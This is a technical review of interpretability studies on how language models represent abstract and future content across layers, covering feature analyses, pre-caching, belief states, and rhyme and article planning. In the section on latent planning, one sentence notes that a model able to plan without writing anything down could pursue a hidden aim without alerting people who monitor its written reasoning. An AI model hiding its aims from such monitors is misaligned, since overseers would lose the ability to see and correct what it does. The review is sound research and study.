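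$$\text{share}(\alpha)=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\|h_1-h_0\|^2}$$

If a layer only passes on the blend, the share is close to $\alpha$, and this was roughly the case in the early layers. From about 38% of the way through the model, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold value of $\alpha$. In these layers, the activation represented one country or the other, even when the input was an almost even mixture.

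So something in the model changes near the first boundary. But both countries were in the input, so the change marks where the model resolves an ambiguity in its input. It does not show that the later layers hold more abstract content, or that the earlier ones hold none. When the input was unambiguous, the lens detected the country after only a few layers, so the early band is at least partly legible.

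### Features that read tokens and features that write them

Each SAE feature has an encoder vector $a_i$, which determines when the feature activates, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng compared the first with the model's token embeddings $W_E$ and the second with its unembedding $W_U$:

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_i=W_E\,a_i,\qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_i=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

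Each formula gives one score per vocabulary token. A feature is input-oriented if its highest scores in $\ell^{\text{in}}_i$ belong to a coherent group of tokens, such as spelling variants of one word. It is output-oriented if the same holds for $\ell^{\text{out}}_i$. Liu and Deng counted a group as coherent if its tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and the scores were concentrated on a few of them.

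In Llama-3.1-8B, input-oriented features are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third. Output-oriented features start near zero and make up more than half of the dictionary at the last layer. The two kinds are equally common at layer 11 of 32, where each accounts for less than 1% of features. By this measure, representations are farthest from both input and output about a third of the way through the model, which corresponds to a depth near the start of the middle band in Sonnet 4.5.

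The split is harder to see in Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Its token-aligned features are common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In both model families, the interaction between features and the next layer's attention is strongest in the middle layers, so some features that match no token may mainly route information.

Liu and Deng also tested whether output-oriented features do what the scores predict. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing an output-oriented feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did. But like the logit lens, the comparison with $W_U$ skips all the later layers, so it misses features that promote particular words only after further processing. The comparison with $W_E$ has the same problem in deeper layers.

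Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used two interventions to locate the layers tied to the input and those tied to the output. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". One intervention added the difference between two months' average activations to the activation at the starting month's token. The other changed the activation at the final token, using the difference between average activations for prompts with different predicted answers. Intervening on the starting month was effective in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and intervening on the final token was effective in the last third.

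This suggests two phases instead of three, with the output phase starting much earlier than 92%. But the two boundaries are defined differently. The late boundary in Sonnet 4.5 is where the lens readout turns into the next token, while the boundary in the months experiment is where a vector for the answer begins to work. A model could represent an answer before converting it into a token. Editing the starting month would also stop working once attention had copied the month to the final position, whether or not the copy was abstract. The experiment covers only one type of task, and the answer was always the next token.

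### Context and dimensionality

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Lin and colleagues found that the average nonlocality of features (how widely their activation depends on earlier tokens) rose through the first half of the network and levelled off around layers 13 to 16. It did not then decline, although one might expect it to if late layers only prepared the next token. The pattern was similar in the three largest models they tested, on encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and code. They call this "suggestive, although not conclusive" evidence that later layers process more contextual and semantic information.

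Some rise in this measure is inevitable, because before the first attention layer a position's vector can depend only on its own token. The plateau is more informative. It suggests that late layers can be far from the input by this measure but close to the output. For example, a feature could depend on a whole paragraph and simply raise the probability that the next token is "Wait".

Other studies look for the abstract layers by measuring intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Including twice as many neighbours therefore requires multiplying the distance by $2^{1/d}$, an increase of 41% in two dimensions and 7% in ten. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used such distance ratios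 to estimate the dimension at each layer of five 32-layer models, based on activations at the last token of 20-token passages.

The dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20 in four of the models, and the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23 in the fifth, OPT. The peak was absent in untrained models, and the dimension stayed low on shuffled text, so the peak reflects something learned about language. Across the peak, probes for sentence length became less accurate, while probes for word order, semantic coherence and the plausible order of events reached or approached their best accuracy. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the peak an abstraction phase.

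After the peak, the syntactic and semantic probes generally stayed about as accurate, and individual words became easier to recover again. The late layers therefore kept the abstract information while gaining more concrete information, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also place abstraction in the middle layers, but found that intrinsic dimension falls there. They wrote the same patterns in two vocabularies with no words in common, so that ABBA could be "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the representations of matching patterns were most alike, a probe trained to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary worked best on the other, and the identity of the visible token was harder to recover. Four other models showed the same general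 trends.

Interventions also suggest that the middle layers matter for task performance. Zhang and colleagues scored attention heads by how much they seemed to combine information instead of preserving it, and the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B, removing high-scoring heads first reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing low-scoring heads first reduced it least. The evidence comes mainly from mathematical and symbolic tasks, which have abstract rules that are easy to define but may not represent language in general.

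The disagreement over dimension could come from the data. Cheng and colleagues compared thousands of unrelated passages, while Zhang and colleagues compared successive steps in solutions to school mathematics problems, which may vary in fewer ways. The choice of formula also matters. A common linear measure is the participation ratio:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

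Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If 100 directions each have a variance of 1 and one more has a variance of 1,000, the ratio is only 1.2, although all 101 directions may carry information.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured dimensionality in eight models using the participation ratio and a related measure. All eight had a bottleneck in the middle layers and a rise near the end, but only the Qwen models had an early peak. The middle values were too close to the minimum to distinguish one model's bottleneck from another's. Haim and McNamee scaled every vector to the same length to reduce the influence of outliers. For full stops at the end of different passages, dimensionality rose and fell early, then stayed stable. For varied tokens, the profile was broader and often had several peaks. Dimensionality therefore can't show where representations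 are most abstract without independent evidence about what the activations represent.

### Losing words without gaining meaning

A model can make words harder to recover without making their meaning easier to recover. Zhang and colleagues treat the loss of token identity in the middle layers as a sign that relational structure is replacing it. But in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that information about both words and meaning was weak around 40–60% of the way through the layers. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts.

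One of their tests used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many of the sentence's words but differed in meaning. A layer passed if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor. When activations were averaged over all tokens, the pass rate often fell in the middle layers and then recovered. Errors caused by shared words became less common in later layers but occurred at every depth. Even the models trained on meaning often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects.

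This seems to contradict the steady semantic accuracy that Cheng and colleagues found after their dimensionality peak. Part of the difference may be that a probe can pick out the relevant directions, while all directions affect the distance between vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip on classification tasks that used trained probes. However, performance at reranking search results stayed about level with depth, and clustering generally improved. The dip is compatible with the ABBA result, since a layer could represent a pattern of repetition well and the meaning of a sentence poorly.

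### Relations that peak twice

A simple hierarchy would represent single objects first, then relations between them, then relations between relations. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) tested this with very short texts. Probes predicted whether an object had a property (e.g. whether an apple is edible), whether two things were related (e.g. a church and an organ), and whether an analogy was valid. The valid analogies included "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", and the hardest invalid ones swapped the last two nouns.

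In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the results supported the hierarchy. Properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15.

In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, relations and analogies each peaked twice, first around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. The same double peak appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5. Bogdan suggests that the level of abstraction may fluctuate, or that large models may run more than one hierarchy in parallel. The peaks were clearest in what the attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream. A dip between them therefore means that those layers add less information about the relation, though the stream may still contain it.

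The first peak comes less than a fifth of the way through the model, well before the lens output becomes legible in Sonnet 4.5. This compares different models, and the evidence for the peak comes only from probes, but it is still a reason to doubt that early layers represent only surface features of the text.

Late layers can also hold information from much earlier in the text without making it more abstract. Bogdan placed about 100 words of identical filler after each short text and applied the probes at the last word of the filler. The probes still performed well above chance, for instance at telling whether the two objects in the opening sentence were related, but the information was now strongest in deeper layers. Holding such a narrow fact looks more like compressed storage than a summary of the passage.

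### Depth as a guide to abstraction

The following table converts these findings to approximate shares of each model's depth.

| Finding | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Relations and analogies peak (Bogdan) | Llama-3.3-70B | 15–20% and 31–41% |
| Fewest token-aligned features (Liu and Deng) | Llama-3.1-8B | 34% |
| High intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | Four models with 32 layers | 20–60% |
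| High intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | OPT-6.7B | 53–72% |
| Words and meaning both weak (Rizwan and colleagues) | Several | 40–60% |
| Nonlocality levels off (Lin and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | 50–60% |
| Edits to the prediction take over (Haim and McNamee) | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | 67% |
| Middle band of the lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38–92% |

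The first and last few layers are poor places to search for representations far from text, so depth is a reasonable guide to where to start looking. But it is not a usable measure of abstraction, because a relative depth found in one model may not apply to another, as with OPT, and layers that score as most abstract on one measure can score poorly on another. Features within a single layer also vary widely in abstraction, as the "Robert" and hedging features do.

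A feature's layer indicates how close it is to the output somewhat better than it indicates how abstract it is. In the experiment on avoiding a country's name, the concept of France was equally abstract in earlier and later layers, but its vector mainly promoted the word "France" only in the later ones. Researchers who know a feature's layer therefore still need to vary the wording and intervene on the feature.

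## Why would next-word training produce features that do not serve the next word?

Representations far from the next token are puzzling, because pretraining scores a model only on next tokens. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model learns by reducing the loss

$$L=\sum_i L_i,\qquad L_i=-\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

Each term covers one prediction, but the terms are connected, so a model can have reason to compute something at position $i$ other than what helps it predict $x_{i+1}$. Even a single prediction can depend on something not stated in any token.

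### Training signal from later predictions

Because of attention, the state at position $i$ affects the later losses as well as $L_i$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the whole sum. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}L_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ train a state to help predict its own next token, and those with $j>i$ train it to help predict later ones.

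In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways an early state can be useful later. In **pre-caching**, the model computes something irrelevant to its current prediction because it will help with a later one. With **breadcrumbs**, the features that help with the current prediction also happen to help with a later one. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models without the $j>i$ terms. Later positions could still read earlier states, but training no longer rewarded those states for being useful to later positions.

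One experiment used an artificial task in which the model received a random number $x_n$ and a switch at each position. The correct output was $x_n$ if the switch was off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers if it was on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the output there, but it saves computation at later positions. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do it, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never needed. With the switch on 30% of the time, their normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

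On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens reached only 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the Pythia runs started from normally trained models, so part of the difference may reflect how much each model had to unlearn.

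### Tracing a feature to its training signal

These comparisons measure how much a whole model relies on pre-caching, but they do not explain where a particular feature came from. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced individual features in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* and described another source, **circuit sharing**. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model will tend to compute it at others where it has no use.

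For the state at a given layer and position $i$, they split the gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

The superscript sg marks a gradient calculated with the state held constant. Subtracting it leaves only the signal that passes through the state. To apply this to a feature, the researchers trained a model, found the feature's direction with a probe, and retrained the model with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the second run, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final value.

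The researchers call a feature useless for the next token if an optimal next-token predictor could do without it. In one toy task, ten random tokens were followed by ten copies of whichever token had most often come after "A". During the random half, knowing that the preceding token was "A" is useless because the next token is random. The models represented this fact least reliably when both pre-caching and circuit sharing were blocked. Without pre-caching, the models could not learn the task. The task takes two attention steps, one to mark the tokens that follow an "A" and one to look for the marks, and the first step improves only later predictions.

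The researchers also trained a small transformer on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which the positions of the discs determine the legal moves. A square counts as useful for the next token if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each signal's contribution to the representation of the squares.

| Signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
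|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal had no detectable effect on the useless squares, and most of their representation came from circuit sharing. Probes could still read these squares better than chance, though less well than the useful ones. The results come from a single training run, but they fit the theory well, because a square that is irrelevant at one move often matters at another, and the same weights represent the board at both.

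Tiny models trained on simple children's stories learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with and without pre-caching. Pre-caching substantially influenced only one of the tested features, a token's position in the story. Yet the myopic models had a much higher loss (3.29 compared with 2.53), so they must have lacked something the tested features did not cover. This gap is far larger than the 0.12 in the GPT-2 experiment, although the models were smaller. The data and training length also differed, so the gap does not depend on model size alone.

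Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much. For Gemma-2-2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one SAE feature at a time at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's later predictions changed:

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token $j$, measured by KL divergence. A high $Q$ means the feature mainly affects tokens after the next one. Features with very high or very low $Q$ were more likely to concern code, mathematics or text structure. Steering with high-$Q$ features also made the model write more code and punctuation. This is plausible because an opening bracket in code, for example, constrains text well beyond the next token.

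The researchers expected high-$Q$ features to best predict specific later tokens. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, but these maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result does suggest that pre-cached features are mostly not early guesses at upcoming words. It is weaker evidence that the model makes no preparations, because a feature for an open bracket could shape the next ten tokens without helping to predict which token comes fifth. $Q$ also describes only the finished model, and the measurements covered only about ten tokens after the feature.

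### Inferring the hidden state of the source

Training also rewards a model for working out what kind of process is producing the text, because this helps with later predictions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. A reader who joins partway through has to infer the state from the digits.

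After "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", two cases are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random digit and the fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and the fixed 1 comes next. The next digit is therefore again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that digit is 0, the first history becomes "010", which must continue with 0, while the second becomes "100", which must continue with 1. A predictor that did not distinguish the two histories would predict the next digit as well as possible, but would then have to guess the one after.

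A **belief state** is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. After each token $x$, an ideal observer updates the belief $\eta$ to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ab}$ is the probability that a source in state $a$ emits $x$ and moves to state $b$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. If the states are listed in the order "fixed 0 next", "fixed 1 next" and "random digit next", the belief is $(0,0,1)$ after "01" and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ after "10". With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

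Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sources and used linear regression to map activations to the ideal beliefs. For one three-state source, the beliefs form a fractal pattern in the triangle, and the regression recovered it from the last layer. But for that source, differences in belief closely track differences in next-token predictions. A source that emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ provided a better test, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

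In that case, no single layer, including the last, contained the full pattern. The regression recovered it only from all the layers combined. This fits the theory, because a model can drop a distinction just before the output if that distinction makes no difference to the next token.

Ordinary text has no known list of hidden states, which makes the idea harder to test. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated feature directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and sometimes switched to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on the documents tracked the ideal belief about the active direction fairly well ($R^2=0.49$). A probe on its activations identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal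 observer with access to Gemma's probabilities.

A control model trained on text where the direction jumped at random still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the score did not require learning the ring. But only the model trained on the ring arranged the eight states in the right circular order. The experiment shows that a model can infer a hidden variable from natural-looking text, but it is weaker evidence about features with no immediate use, because the active direction also influenced the next token.

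In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like patterns without planting any beforehand. In five of 13 candidate groups of features, a mixture of the group's features predicted next tokens better than any single feature in it. Steering supported only one of these five, which appears to relate to grammatical person, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

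### Looking back instead of carrying forward

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size state, so it must store any difference that will matter later or lose it. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a transformer can have the same final-layer state after A as after B and still predict perfectly, using attention to recover the first letter when it reaches C.

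The earlier layers must still distinguish A from B, or attention could not recover the difference later. But they may represent only the letter itself and no conclusion drawn from it. Likewise, with the source of repeating digits, a transformer could compute the state only at the third digit, using all three. It would predict perfectly without representing the belief at the second digit.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs in roughly this way. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on tokens further back, and the MLP then turns the sum into the correct belief. The model must infer the belief afresh at each position because attention in a one-layer model can read only embeddings. Deeper models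 may instead pass conclusions from earlier positions to later ones.

A model can also predict almost perfectly while compressing its state poorly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan. With ordinary next-token training, the model's top prediction on familiar kinds of routes was always a legal turn. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the model continued them identically only 65% of the time. Also training each state to predict the next state raised this to 71%, cut the effective number of dimensions from 160 to 53, and increased the share of valid routes after random detours from 85% to 95%.

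Sometimes training fails to find a useful representation. In one task that Hu and colleagues studied, a model is given a graph with several arms leading out from a start node and has to write the path to a target. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because every later node has just one successor. Ordinary transformers quickly learn to follow the edges, after which only the first step provides any further training signal. Hu and colleagues proved that learning the first step from this signal alone is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which gradient descent does badly. The models chose an arm at random, although a transformer can represent the solution.

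### Counting characters to place a line break

Predicting the very next token can also require a feature that is far from any token. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. That depends on the length of the line so far, which no token gives. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

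In one prompt, the width was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The likely continuation was "aluminum" with a full stop, which needs ten characters including the space. Only eight were left, so the model started a new line. It reached this decision in several steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for long and short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.
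2. Other heads compare the count with the width of the previous line to estimate how many characters remain.
3. Late in the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it expects to write next. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The extra dimensions keep neighbouring counts distinguishable and make the comparison in the second step possible. An attention head can rotate the curve for the current count so that it aligns with the curve for the line width just before the limit is reached. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

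Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, replacing the part of the activation that encoded the count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the count, even though the Jacobian lens showed no numbers in similar passages.

Ordinary next-token training can reward this count directly, because the count determines where the line breaks go. The other signals may also contribute. The model keeps count in the middle of a line, where a break is not yet possible, as we would expect from circuit sharing. The line-break token also carries the width of the line it ends. That width is probably little help in predicting the next line's first word, but later positions use it to determine when to break again. This looks like pre-caching, though Gurnee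 and colleagues did not trace the training signal.

### Which distant features should arise?

The most reliable distant features should be those that often improve the next-word prediction, such as grammar, line length or who is speaking. These features can be highly abstract without involving any planning, so distance from the input needs less explanation than distance from the output.

Features that help only later should arise where the later prediction is common enough to matter and too hard to compute from scratch. A transformer has a fixed number of layers at each position, so work done at earlier positions leaves more layers for the rest of the computation. When the answer is easy to recover from earlier tokens, training puts less pressure on the model to prepare it. The amount of preparation should therefore vary by task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that internal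 representations held more information about later tokens in path-finding than in text generated by a simple grammar.

A model may still form a plan later from the same text when a probe finds none at an earlier position. A feature that a probe does find may have no function at that position, because circuit sharing can put it there. A model should be most likely to form a plan for a distant passage when an early choice restricts what can follow, as a rhyme scheme does. Next-token training does not directly reward representing a goal or fact that affects no token in the training text, though the model could still acquire such a representation as a by-product.

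## How far ahead do representations of future text reach?

A rhyme scheme gives a model a reason to plan ahead, but the model could also start a line with no plan and find a rhyme at the last moment. To separate these cases, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define **latent planning** by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that

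1. causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write earlier words that make it fit (backward planning).

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the first condition holds. The second condition probably doesn't hold, because a model can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

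Many studies instead train a probe to predict a later token from the current activation, which meets neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict 24, the token ten places ahead, from the activation at "4", although the model only has to add two to the last number. The probe can do this by learning the sequence itself, so the model need not have represented 24. As with any probe, success also would not show that the model uses the information.

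The stricter definition matters for safety. A model that could plan without writing anything down might pursue a hidden aim without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning.

### A rabbit at the line break

The best-known evidence for both conditions comes from the couplet in which Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features at the line break. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed the line's last word by suppressing both candidates and activating a feature for "green" at the line break, but the same intervention had no effect at any other token.

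To test for backward planning, they traced what led the model to write "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote a transition that suited "habit". Injecting a different end word also changed whole lines. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but when they injected "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

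Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a target researchers supply, but not how often it sets one itself. In unmodified poems, they found features for planned words only about half the time. Their feature dictionary may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

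### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a much shorter plan in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun, so the plan has to reach only one token past the next.

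All five models did well when the answer needed "a", the more common article. When it needed "an", the two smallest models still always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models did better, and only the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time. In a similar task that began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the smaller models could do the subtraction but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their errors were not simply due to lacking the answer.

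To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. At the word "is", they found "accountant" features that activated other features promoting "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly predicted "a", amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because the models predict "a" by default and use the upcoming noun only to predict "an".

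Most of the interventions' effect seems to pass through the intermediate features that promote an article. The direction for "accountant" could also raise the score of "an" directly, if it overlaps with the output direction for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which left only the direct route to the output. The effects became much weaker, and amplification lowered performance as often as it improved it.

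The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens, which would involve no planning. This explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the model also showed planning features.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

The same Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing couplets. The 14B model rhymed perfectly about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Partway through that line, features that signal the approaching end of a line made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

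Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, and had the steered model complete each. If the model had written towards the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line, but it did so about equally often from both.

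They did find a few short-range plans in the larger models. For example, some features promoted "night" slightly before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers injected such features into the openings of simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a very different conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen3 family. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Instead of using features, they steered with the difference between two averages:

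$$s=1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}}-\bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{pain}}$ is the average activation at one position over first lines that rhyme with "pain", and $\bar h_{\text{sick}}$ is the same average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding this vector at a single token, the last word of the first line, made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme also changed. When steered towards "-ight", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

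Their test of backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model complete what remains. The model then has nothing to rhyme with, so only the wording of the second line can favour the rhyme. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme at similar rates.

The findings disagree partly because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues compare the result with chance, so they can detect slight preparation. Hanna and Ameisen compare two lines while steering still supplies the new rhyme, and the steering could hide a small contribution from the wording. But the test without the first line can give a positive result even when there is no plan. A first line that ends in "night" can lead to a second line about light, so a shared topic could make an "-ight" word more likely. The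 steering vectors may encode some of that topic as well as the sound.

The two studies also use different standards to judge a model's choice of article. Maar and colleagues steered at the question mark towards a noun that takes the other article, and found that this changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" and "an". A small model can show such a shift and still choose the wrong article most of the time. Each steering vector also contrasted a noun that takes "a" with one that takes "an", so it might have encoded the article directly. The frozen-feature test on Qwen-3 guards against this possibility, but steering alone does not.

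### From the rhyme word to the line break

Maar and colleagues' main intervention acts on a word the model has just read, so it does not show whether the model stores a plan anywhere else. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines this question in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They started with ordinary text as a control. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and trained linear probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead:

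$$\hat p(x_{t+k})=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t+b)$$

A prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better at any layer than a baseline that always guesses the most frequent tokens.

In couplets, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than that distance would suggest. They also did better than probes at the words in between, which are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between probes at the line break and probes at the next token grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but clear in the largest ones.

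This looks like planning that emerges with scale, but attention could have copied the sound of the rhyme word to the line break, where later computation doesn't use it. To test this, Ma and Rui used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched all layers at one position. Each number is based on 100 completions.

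| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in this model, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and control shifted to the line break around layer 30 of 62. The line break's effect peaked at layer 33, where patching redirected 63% of the rhymes. This estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates that ranged from 40% to 90% per pair, but steering with a larger set of prompts showed the same shift.

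They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching any single head had no effect, so they patched together the five heads through which the line break attends most strongly to the last word, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28. To isolate this route, they changed only the last word, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

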